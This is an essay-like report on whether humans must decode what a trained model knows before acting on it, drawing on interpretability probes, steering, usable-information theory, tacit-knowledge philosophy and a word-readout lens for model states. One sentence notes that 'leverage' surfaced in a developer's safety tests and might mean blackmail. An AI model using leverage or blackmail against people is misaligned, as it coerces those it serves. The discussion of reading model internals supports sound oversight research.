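# Must People Be Able to Decode What a Machine Knows Before They Can Act on It?

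## The question and the terms it depends on

An artificial intelligence model trained on data picks up information that nobody programmed into it, including some that nobody has ever put into words. A branch of AI research called interpretability tries to turn this information into statements that people can understand. Philosophers and sociologists have studied a human version of the problem since at least the 1960s under the name tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but cannot explain. Both lines of work bear on whether people have to decode what a machine has learned before they can act on it.

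A medical case makes the question concrete. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a language model 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model's written replies picked out 65 of the 144. Yet a simple classifier that looked only at the numbers inside the model, and never at its reply, separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly: for a random pair with one of each, it scored the hazardous one higher about 98 times in 100. (Some caution is in order. One physician had written half of the cases for the study, and 132 of the 144 hazards sat in that half, so a classifier that merely told written cases from real ones would already manage about 83 in 100.)

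Suppose a doctor gets both outputs for one patient, a reply that treats the message as routine and a classifier score that ranks it as urgent. She can respond by phoning the patient. But she can't tell from the score alone whether the problem is, for example, a drug interaction or the start of a stroke, so she doesn't know what to ask first or which medicine to stop. If she also runs the clinic's software, the score gives her no way to make the model write the right reply next time.

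### What is inside a trained model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. To process a message, the model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them. These lists are the model's internal states. They differ from message to message, but the weights are fixed after training and are the same for every patient. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model behind the 65 caught hazards, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers for each word or piece of a word at each layer.

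*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, whose programmers could open a knowledge base and find a line stating that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, a single weight generally does not correspond to a single rule, because training spreads each piece of information over many weights and makes each weight serve many pieces. But the network still contains information that helps it answer "Paris". In this report, "machine-held knowledge" means information in a trained model's weights or internal states that helps it perform a task, whether or not anyone can state that information.

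Researchers have two basic tools for working with what a model knows. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal states. Researchers run the model on cases with known answers, record the states, and fit the classifier to distinguish cases with different answers. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the state by a coefficient, add up the results, and compare the total with a cut-off. Probing leaves the model unchanged, whereas steering alters the states while the model runs in order to change its output. Basu and colleagues, for example, averaged the states for hazards the model had caught and, separately, for hazards it had missed, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the state while the model was writing its reply.

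A successful probe shows that simple arithmetic can extract information from a model's states, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) repeat this old warning in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, and their experiment shows how information can be present in the states but missing from the answer. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its states still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, on the same scale where the triage probe scored 0.98 and guessing scores 0.5.

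The team then looked for where the verdict was lost. Before a model prints a word, it computes a score for each candidate word, and the gap between the scores for YES and NO tended to be wider when the conclusion really followed. Ranking the cases by that gap alone, without a probe, scored 0.89. But YES scored higher than NO in every case. Shifting the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model, with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

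So most of the "hidden" knowledge was hidden only from someone who saw just the word the model printed. These were small models on an artificial logic task, and the result may not carry over to larger systems or messier questions. But it's a good reason to ask who the knowledge is hidden from whenever someone reports hidden knowledge.

### Explicit, decodable, actionable

A reader is anyone or anything that extracts information from a representation, such as a person, a probe or another model. Information is explicit for a reader who can extract it with little further computation. The triage verdict was explicit for a linear probe but not at all explicit for a doctor looking at 3,584 numbers. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, likewise ask anyone who calls human knowledge explicit or tacit to specify for whom and when.

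*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "explicit" differently. It calls knowledge explicit when the knowledge sits in a medium separate from the system that produced it and others can read, cite and revise it directly. Anything that exists only in weights or states counts as implicit, however easily a probe can read it. That standard is sensible for people who want a shared library of facts. The paper lists what such a library allows that weights allow only weakly or not at all: inspecting an entry, testing it against new data, tracing it to its source, and correcting it without retraining. The standard is too blunt for the triage case, because it puts a verdict that a probe can read in one step in the same category as one that nobody has found a way to extract.

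People often run together three further ideas.

Information is *explicit in principle* if some possible reader could extract it, with no limit on that reader's time, skill or size. This standard is very easy to meet, because the weights and the input together determine what the model computes, so an unlimited reader could presumably extract whatever is there. Budding allows for an exception, a structure that guides a network's behaviour but that no one could describe in meaningful terms even in principle. She adds that whether a structure is describable depends on the concepts available, since one with no name in everyday speech may have one in a technical vocabulary.

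Information is *human-decodable* if a person can translate the representation into a statement of its content that they understand. In the triage case, whether the information is decodable depends on whether its content is taken to be the verdict or the grounds for it. The doctor understands the verdict, roughly "this message resembles the ones that physicians called hazardous", because the researchers picked that label before they trained the probe. She has no access to the grounds, meaning whichever words in the message or medical regularity moved the score. Many disputes over whether people need to understand a model probably arise because one side is thinking of verdicts and the other of grounds.

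Information is *actionable* if it lets a particular person make a better choice among the actions open to them than they would have made without it. The triage score is actionable for a doctor who has time to phone only forty of four hundred patients, but not for one who phones everybody anyway. Decision theorists measure this improvement as the value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker gets from seeing a signal before choosing. Ordinary usage tends to treat actionability as part of knowledge. Gao and colleagues cite a widely shared intuition that knowledge is information that somebody has organised and made actionable. Under that definition, it is hard to ask whether people can organise information without being able to act on it, or act on it without organising it.

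There are two claims to test, and either might be false. One is that decoding is necessary, meaning people cannot act on machine-held knowledge until someone has decoded it. The other is that decoding is sufficient, meaning people can act on the knowledge once they have decoded it.

The best reason to think people must decode what a machine knows before acting on it is that the machine's answers can rest on bad grounds that nobody has noticed. Budding describes a vision model that seemed to recognise horses very well until researchers found that it was responding to a watermark on every horse picture in the training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. A column in *Communications of the ACM* describes how surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles could easily mislead an approved melanoma detector, and raises the question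 of how far a physician can trust a system that shares little with her beyond raw data.

Several ways of acting on what a machine knows seem to require little or no decoding of its grounds, which counts against the claim that decoding is necessary. People can learn from a machine's examples, as apprentices do from a master who explains nothing. They can trust a new output because of the machine's track record, meaning its measured accuracy on past cases. Or they can ask for a certificate, an object that lets them check a result without knowing how it was found. For example, if a machine claims that a large number is not prime and supplies two factors, people can confirm the claim by multiplying them.

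### Acting on the world and acting on the machine

The target of the action also matters. The doctor who phones a patient is using what the machine knows to act in the world, while the engineer who tries to make the model write better replies is acting on the machine itself. Discussions of interpretability often mix these two kinds of action, which may have quite different requirements.

To help the patient, the doctor needs a signal that tracks real danger reliably enough, and arrives early enough, to change what she does. It doesn't matter to her whether the model itself uses that signal. The engineer's problem is harder in one respect, because he needs a lever, meaning some part of the model he can change to correct the wrong answers without altering the right ones. A probe supplies a signal but may not supply a lever. Basu and colleagues had a probe that was nearly perfect on their cases,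 but the methods they tried for correcting the model fixed only a minority of its missed hazards. Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, repaired most of their model's failure by moving one cut-off, without an account of how the network checks an inference.

The medical literature has a phrase, the "knowledge-action gap", that can blur the distinction, since the action in question is the machine's own output. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports such a gap in cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next clinical step and the final decision did not follow it. An oncologist who read the reasoning could take the right step anyway, and for her nothing would need decoding, because the step is there in plain English. (An automatic scorer found these cases by looking for a mention of the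 step. A model may mention a step among several without favouring it, so the share of cases in which it "had" the answer could well be lower.)

### Tacit and explicit knowledge in people

The slogan of the older debate comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise one face among a million but usually cannot say how. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan does not specify whether the telling is impossible at any one moment or permanently impossible.

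Polanyi had a theory of why people find it hard to tell what they know. A person attends *from* many small clues *to* the whole they form, and when she turns her attention to the clues themselves, she loses sight of the whole. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, illustrates this with a portrait of the journalist Ida B. Wells that an artist assembled from many small photographs. A viewer who looks at the photographs one by one no longer sees Wells.

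Polanyi also had an example that cuts against the sufficiency claim, though he was after something else. He worked out what a cyclist must do to stay upright. If the bicycle tips by an angle α while moving at speed v, the rider has to steer into a curve whose radius r obeys

r ∝ v² / α

A learner can understand every symbol in this formula and still fall off the bicycle. The formula is human-decodable, but it is not actionable for the rider. It may be what an engineer needs, though, to build a bicycle-riding robot, which can react much faster than a human.

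Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject in the 1970s by following British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. He found that no one managed it from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had picked up something crucial through personal contact. For example, the length of one electrical lead mattered, and some builders got it right without knowing that it mattered, because they copied a working design. Thornton objects that this can hardly be tacit *knowledge*, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. That is a fair point about the word, but it makes the case more interesting for the question of action, because the lasers worked although neither the original builders nor the copiers had decoded the fact that made them work.

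Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or an expert not realising what a newcomer needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with human bodies and brains, as in cycling or touch-typing. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living there. He argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. He thinks people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but cannot do so with the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". The three kinds are usually mixed together. Some critics reject the division. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, for example,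 argues that a fully social account of understanding can do without the collective kind.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgments of stories, proofs, code, news and other texts, and tested how well criteria that people can write down predict them. They then trained models directly on the texts and judgments, and in every field these models predicted more than the written criteria did. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but sometimes as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. The gap also grew with the number of people judging, as one would expect if it reflected what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out rival explanations of the gap but have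 not shown that it is tacit knowledge. Even so, the trained models captured something about human taste that the best available written criteria missed.

Collins also distinguishes four things that "making explicit" can mean. *Elaboration* means giving longer, more detailed instructions. *Transformation* means putting the instructions into a form the recipient can use, as a translator does. *Mechanization* means building a machine that does the task. *Explanation* means giving a scientific account of how the task works.

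It is less obvious why mechanization should count as making knowledge explicit. Collins counts it because no one would build a machine unless they could use and interpret it. That reasoning fits a robot whose engineers wrote Polanyi's formula into its steering, but it fits trained networks badly. The column in *Communications of the ACM* describes how AI moved from tasks for which people had explicit knowledge to tasks, such as recognising faces, for which they have only tacit knowledge. Engineers managed the move by supplying examples instead of instructions, and they can use the resulting networks but mostly can't explain how they do the job. A network therefore gives people mechanization without explanation, so someone who hears that machines have made face recognition "explicit" should ask whether it has been explained or only mechanized.

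Lowney objects to Collins that a network performing a skill does not make the skill fully explicable, because the layers between input and output are too tangled for anyone to take apart. He reads the tangle as a sign of something irreducible. That seems too strong, since probes do recover some of what is in those layers, and the fact that nobody can fully untangle them yet doesn't show that it can't be done. Thornton objects that, on Collins's account, a typist's skill becomes less tacit when somebody elsewhere builds a typing machine, even if she never hears of it and types just as before. Thornton concludes that Collins is describing the task rather than anyone's knowledge of it. It seems fairly clear, then, that a machine's mastery of a task doesn't change what a given person can state, though it may change a good deal about what she can get done.

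### Whether networks know anything

Some philosophers will object to calling what a machine holds *knowledge*. Collins himself holds that animals and machines can do things without knowing anything, because they do not share human social life. Others require that a knower have beliefs and justifications. Machine-held knowledge, as defined above, does not require that much, but a more demanding notion in the literature is also useful.

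The philosopher Martin Davies proposed this notion of tacit knowledge in 1990, and Budding gives a full account of it. At one extreme, a system has explicit knowledge of a rule, as when a program looks up a stored statement. At the other, its behaviour merely conforms to the rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and its behaviour on ordinary pictures won't settle which rule it uses. Tacit knowledge lies between these extremes. The system stores no statement of the rule, but a structure inside it causes the behaviour that the rule describes.

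He set three conditions. Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist sights with the name of a city.

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity*: one and the same internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that turn on the same fact. If a network has memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, it fails.
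- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs must share some physical property inside the network that sends them all to that mechanism.

Davies thought networks do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from its pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there is no single shared property. He saw no guarantee of a common mechanism without one.

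Budding answers that the pattern need not be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings as nearby internal states, and that closeness may be enough for a model to process similar inputs in the same way. She cites a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues located what looked like a stored fact in the middle layers of a language model and overwrote it, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to most rewordings of the question, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised sentences one by one, changing its answer to one wording should not have changed its answers to the others.

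She loosens Davies's condition and relies heavily on the experiment to show that the looser version is sufficient. She acknowledges the experiment's limits. The edits did not always generalize and sometimes changed other facts, and the model, GPT-J, is an early one. She calls the evidence "preliminary", which seems right.

Davies's middle notion, tacit knowledge, is useful here mainly because it identifies what an engineer needs and a doctor does not. A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in producing the model's answers, but tacit knowledge in Davies's sense must play a part, so a person could change what the model does by altering it. Finding the right place to make that change is a separate problem. When Hase and colleagues repeated the editing experiment in 2023, edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact.

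## How explicit knowledge is, measured against a given reader

If information is explicit when a reader can extract it with little further computation, we have to specify how much computation counts as little. For example, the expressions "437" and "19 × 23" each fully determine the other, but they make different things explicit. A reader has to factor "437" to find 19 and 23, and has to multiply "19 × 23" to get 437. Someone who knows the product by heart will hardly notice the difference.

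Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, built a definition on this sort of observation. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh traced the everyday idea of explicitness to four properties of printed words. A word sits in a definite place, keeps its meaning when it moves, has one definite meaning, and is available without translation to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh doubted that we can simply assume mental representations have all these properties, and he gave priority to availability. Explicitness, he wrote, concerns "how quickly information can be accessed". One of his conditions is that a system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the amount of information stored. A cloakroom attendant with a numbered ticket finds a coat about as fast among five hundred as among fifty, but an attendant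 with only a description of the coat takes longer when there are more coats.

Steiner thinks the access view confuses how accessible information is with how a system represents it. His test case is knowledge in a network's connection weights. Many facts share the same weights, so no distinct part of the network carries any one of them. On the access view, such a fact can still be explicit if the network can readily use it. Steiner says it isn't, because explicit representation requires a distinct structure, present at that moment, whose function is to carry that content. He also objects that the access view blurs the difference between a fact the system is using now and one it could use.

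For someone who wants to act on what a machine knows, access is surely the thing to measure. Steiner largely agrees, granting that ease of access may settle when a system explicitly *knows* something. His complaint is still useful. A model's weights can hold a fact about a drug interaction for months, but an internal state that carries the fact, and that a probe can read, forms only when a message about the drug comes in. Someone who has the weights but hasn't run the model is therefore a different reader from someone who has the states.

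*Explicitness with psychological ground*, a 1998 paper in *Minds and Machines*, takes a middle position. It keeps a requirement about structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Measuring degrees of explicitness requires a unit, and computer scientists supplied one about twenty years later.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a guessing game. A reader assigns a probability to each possible value of an unknown Y, such as whether a patient is in danger. Once the true value is known, the reader receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to that value. The penalty is zero if p was 100%, one bit if it was 50%, and two bits if it was 25%.

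The letter V stands for the set of prediction rules the reader is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that rules in V can approach when the reader sees nothing. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest they can approach when the reader first sees X, for instance a patient's message or a list of internal states. The V-information from X to Y is the drop from one to the other:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

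If V contains every possible rule, V-information is the information that Claude Shannon defined in 1948, which ignores how hard it is to make the prediction. With a smaller V, it measures how much information a limited reader can get from X. Xu and colleagues add one technical condition, *optional ignorance*, which requires that the reader always be able to disregard X and predict as if it had seen nothing. This guarantees that V-information is never negative.

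The data processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. Computation can increase V-information, however, because V-information depends on what the reader is able to work out. If an army intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages, they contain as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans before decryption as after it, since a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. For a reader who can only read ordinary language, the V-information is close to zero before decryption and large afterwards. V-information can also be greater in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the product appears to be very hard, so for a reader with realistic computing power, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

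For a smaller example of the arithmetic, let A and B be two fair coin tosses, each written as 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1.

| A | B | Y | A × B | A + B − 2(A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without seeing the tosses, nobody can predict Y with better than 50% accuracy, which gives a log loss of one bit. An unlimited reader who sees both tosses knows Y for certain and has zero loss, so the tosses carry 1 bit of Shannon information about Y.

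Now suppose the reader is linear, meaning that it multiplies A and B by coefficients of its choice, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability that Y is 1. For any coefficients, the totals for the two rows where Y is 1 add up to the same number as the totals for the two rows where Y is 0, because each sum includes both coefficients once and the constant twice. Raising one sum raises the other equally, so the reader does best by answering 50% every time, for a loss of one bit, as before. The two tosses therefore carry 0 bits about Y for this reader, although they determine Y.

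If the reader also receives the product A × B as a third input, a weighted sum of the three inputs equals Y exactly, as the last column of the table shows. Subtracting ½ from that sum and multiplying the result by 10 lets the reader give the right answer a probability of 99.3% in every row, for a penalty of about 0.01 bits. Larger multipliers bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. A and B already determine their product, so the third input only supplies the one step that the reader could not do itself.

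Xu and colleagues describe such steps as creating usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) prefer to say in *Data Checklist* that a feature only makes existing information more usable, so the data processing inequality still holds. Both descriptions fit the same mathematics, but the second is less likely to mislead.

The layers of a language model can make information usable by a linear probe, as the product did for the linear reader. In the triage case, the model computes its internal states from the patient's message, so the states cannot contain more Shannon information about the danger than the message does. A linear probe gets the verdict from the states because the layers have already done much of the computation needed to reach it. The states are therefore more explicit than the text for the probe, though less explicit for a person.

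### How much capacity a reader needs

V-information describes one reader at a time. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) instead compare readers, called probes, from the same family that differ in strength, or capacity. For example, a random forest predicts by putting a case through many branching sequences of yes-or-no questions, and its capacity can be the maximum number of questions in a sequence. They train a probe at each capacity, measure its error (the loss) on fresh cases, and plot loss against capacity. The curve starts low if even a weak probe can extract the information, and drops only near the end if extracting it takes a powerful one.

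The explicitness score E turns the curve into a number. They measure the area between the curve and the lowest loss it reaches, and divide by the area of a triangle that represents a steady decline from a baseline loss to the best possible loss:

E = 1 − area / [½ × (highest capacity − lowest capacity) × (baseline loss − best possible loss)]

Suppose the capacities run from 1 to 5, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. The triangle then has an area of 2. A representation with losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 has an area of 0.2 under its curve, so it scores 0.9. One whose loss falls evenly from 1 to 0 scores 0, and one with losses of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 scores −0.5.

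A representation that contains nothing relevant gets a perfect E of 1, because its curve is flat and there is no area between the curve and its lowest point. E is therefore only useful alongside a second score, informativeness, which records how good the predictions get at any capacity. Eastwood and colleagues report both, and illustrate the difference with a noisy copy of the facts and a raw photograph. A linear probe does quite well on the noisy copy and fails on the photograph. But the noise limits what any probe can recover from the copy, so a strong enough probe does better on the photograph.

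Eastwood and colleagues state that the score also depends on the type of probe. Random forests usually test one number at a time ("is the third number above 0.4?"). If a representation spreads a fact across many numbers as a weighted sum, a linear probe recovers it in one step. A forest may need a great many tests to approximate the same sum, so neither probe's result is the true explicitness of the representation.

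The size of a representation also matters. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. The training pictures varied in seven known ways. The researchers then used small neural networks as probes to try to recover those seven facts from lists of different lengths.

| Numbers in the list | Informativeness | Explicitness |
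|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Ten numbers already held nearly all the information, and going from ten to five hundred mainly made it considerably easier to extract. Part of the reason is that a linear probe on a longer list has more coefficients to adjust, which makes it more powerful. Saying that a linear probe can read something is therefore a weaker claim about a large model than about a small one. In a language model, a linear probe on 3,584 numbers has enough coefficients to fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred training cases, so only its results on fresh cases are informative.

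### What a representation adds to what the reader already has

Even a good score on fresh cases may reflect information the reader could have got more easily elsewhere. Researchers usually check for this by running a second probe on a baseline, such as the identity of each word, and subtracting its score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this subtraction can mislead. Most English words have one usual part of speech, but a few, like "record", can be a noun or a verb. A representation that encodes the part of speech only for these ambiguous words contains exactly what the baseline lacks, but it will score lower than the baseline because such words are fairly rare, and the subtraction will give a negative result.

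Their remedy is to give one probe the baseline alone and another probe the baseline together with the representation, and to compare the two. With B for the baseline and R for the representation, the difference estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

The representation is no longer penalized for leaving out what the baseline supplies. Hewitt and colleagues tried this method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of fixed word representations followed by two layers that take context into account. Usable information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first of these two layers to 0.16 in the second when measured by subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured by their method. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Most of what faded was information already available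 from word identity, and the part that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network. The correction made no difference for names or sentiment.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to data instead of internal states. They took a set of tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, as merely offensive, or as neither. A small language model could get 0.649 bits of information about the label from the tweets, and 0.563 bits from a hand-made list of offensive words alone. Once the model had the list, the rest of the tweet added between 0.01 and 0.1 bits, so most of the information it could use was already in the list.

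When the question is whether someone can act, the natural baseline is what that person already has. A doctor has the message and the model's reply, so she needs to know how much a probe adds to them. Subtracting the reply's score from the probe's can understate this if the two are right about different patients.

Conditional probing still requires a choice of V. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes something, and they say that researchers should make it for reasons outside the theory. Some researchers want simple probes, because a powerful probe can compute the answer itself, which is then wrongly credited to the network. Others want powerful probes, because a simple one misses information that is there. The dispute has no general answer, but the intended use often settles the choice. If an engineer plans to run a linear alarm on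 a model's states, a linear V is correct for that purpose, whatever else the network may contain.

### The complete description that nobody can read

Someone might object that there is no need to measure explicitness against a reader, because a network's weights completely describe what it does and so everything in it is already explicit.

This is explicitness in principle, which amounts to choosing the largest possible V. The conclusion follows for a reader with that V, but it then applies to everything else too, including the enemy's encrypted messages. Hewitt and colleagues note that when V contains every function, two representations are equally useful if each can be recovered from the other. A scheme that gave every possible sentence its own serial number would then be exactly as informative as the states of a good language model, so this standard doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

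Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, defends nearly the opposite view. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules describing its behaviour on all inputs. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a program built from IF-THEN rules that engineers in the 1980s wrote after interviewing specialists. Expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no rule set covers everything a language model can do, and that the valuable capabilities are precisely the ones that rules cannot capture.

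The problem is with the term "human-readable". A computer runs a network by adding and multiplying numbers of limited precision, and an engineer could print each operation as a rule, such as "multiply this by 0.0132, add that, and pass on the result". A schoolchild could follow any one of these rules, and the billions of them together would match the model exactly. So not all rule sets are weaker than the model. History shows only that the rule sets people wrote by interviewing experts were weaker.

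Cheng could reply that rules count as human-readable only if a person can take in the whole set. A weaker form of the argument would then survive, since no rule set that short has come close to matching a language model. But the obstacle would then be size, and Cheng insists that it is structural. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. The right angle of his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depends on the last angle of the wrist. Cheng holds that discrete rules cannot express variables that depend on each other continuously in this way. Yet a few lines of mathematics describe how planets pull on one another, even though each planet's motion depends on all the others. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any skill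 and that the difficulty is practical, which sounds like a point about size.

The final step of the argument is weaker still. Even if no readable rule set covers *everything* a model does, the part left over need not be the valuable part. Cheng mentions an earlier theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the failures are common or matter to anyone. In the comparison by Spangher and colleagues, written criteria captured most of what was predictable in human preferences about texts, even in the fields where they did worst, so it would be strange to call the remainder the only part worth having. Cheng also accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value, which makes the practical disagreement smaller than the title suggests.

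### What a human reader can use

Knowing what V is for a person would be very useful. Xu and colleagues appeal to human readers when they say that plain text is easier for anyone to use than encrypted text, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) includes human learners among the readers the definition covers. But nobody seems to have measured V-information for people who look at a model's internal states, and doing so would be hard for several reasons.

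Researchers can't assume that results for linear probes apply to people. A person can see at a glance whether exactly one of two coins shows heads, which a linear reader cannot compute, but she cannot add up 3,584 weighted numbers in her head, which a linear reader does instantly. Success with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is almost within human reach. Tools also change what a person can use. If the doctor has the probe on her laptop, she and the laptop together form a reader that can use the states. To measure human V, researchers must first decide how much time, training and equipment the person has.

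The definition also requires the *best* rule in V. For neural networks, researchers only approximate that rule, by training on some cases and testing on others. A person may need weeks to learn a rule, and learning it changes her, so researchers can't reset her and try again with a different baseline. V could range from only what she would do this afternoon, which describes her present habits, to everything she could learn in a lifetime with any tools, which approaches the unlimited reader.

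Optional ignorance requires that a reader be able to disregard an input, and it's doubtful that people always can. A program can do it by setting a coefficient to zero. But a doctor who has seen an alarming but meaningless number may be unable to put it out of her mind, and her predictions may get worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* includes human learners without caveat, but for people the condition looks like something to test.

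Poor initial guesses, by contrast, inflate the figure. Someone who only ever states probabilities of 90% or 10% incurs an average penalty of 1.74 bits on a fair coin toss. If she sees the coin, she gives 90% to the side showing, and her penalty falls to 0.15 bits. She gains about 1.58 bits, although the outcome contains only one bit of information. V-information measures a reader's improvement over their own starting point, so a large figure for human readers might mean that the display was clear or that their first guesses were bad.

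Researchers could still run a modest experiment. They could give one group of doctors the patients' messages and another group the messages plus a display of the model's states, ask both for probabilities within a time limit, and compare the penalties. This would measure how much that display helped those doctors, which may be all a hospital needs to know. It would not show that the doctors had decoded anything, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities they give. A doctor who has learned that a certain pattern in the display usually means trouble can score the same as one who knows why.

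### Words a model is disposed to say

A probe can output only a label that somebody chose in advance, such as "hazardous". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens that takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. The lens translates an internal state into a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later in the text.

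The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the state at one position in a text would change the model's final layer at that position and all later ones. They average the result over many positions and a thousand texts, which gives one fixed grid of coefficients, J, for each layer. To read a state h, they apply

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The averaging is meant to separate what a state makes the model likely to say in general from how the model uses that state in one text.

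When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model counted to five while the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. On other inputs, the readouts indicated a bug in some code and the function of a protein the model had seen only as a raw sequence.

The researchers also intervened on what the lens shows. They suppressed the *J-space*, their name for the states that a small number of these word patterns can make up. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding word patterns undid most of the improvement. So at least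 some of what the lens reads plays a part in what the model does, which a successful probe alone would not show.

The lens partly measures what people can decode. It is a fixed reader, it needs no labelled cases, and its output is in words that people know. In the triage case, it might show "overdose" or "stroke" while the model processes a message, which would give the doctor some of the grounds that a score alone leaves out.

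The lens misses a great deal, though. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, usually a word or part of one. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers say that it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. A blank readout is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks some piece of information. A model could plausibly recognise a dangerous message through automatic processing that the lens doesn't detect.

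The word "verbalizable" also refers to the model's disposition to speak, not to whether a person understands the result. The word "leverage", for example, came up in Anthropic's safety tests and could refer to blackmail, borrowed money or a crowbar. Readers can often tell which from the surrounding text, but they may guess wrong if they have only the list. To find out how much people learn from the lists, researchers would have to show them to some readers but not others and see whose predictions improve.

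## What a piece of information is worth to someone who must decide

Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk of stroke is 3% rather than 2% can predict more accurately, but she will probably send the patient home either way. Her prediction would still improve as measured by V-information. To know whether the figure is actionable, we also need to know what she can do and how good or bad each result would be.

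Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations of AI models. They describe a decision task by four things:

- the *states*, meaning the possible facts that the decision depends on and that the person doesn't know
- the *actions* open to the person
- the *utility* u(a, s), which is the payoff of taking action a when the true state is s
- the *prior*, which is how probable each state is before any evidence comes in

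A *signal*, V, is whatever the person sees before choosing, such as an X-ray or a risk score. The last part of the setup is a record of how often each value of the signal occurs with each state.

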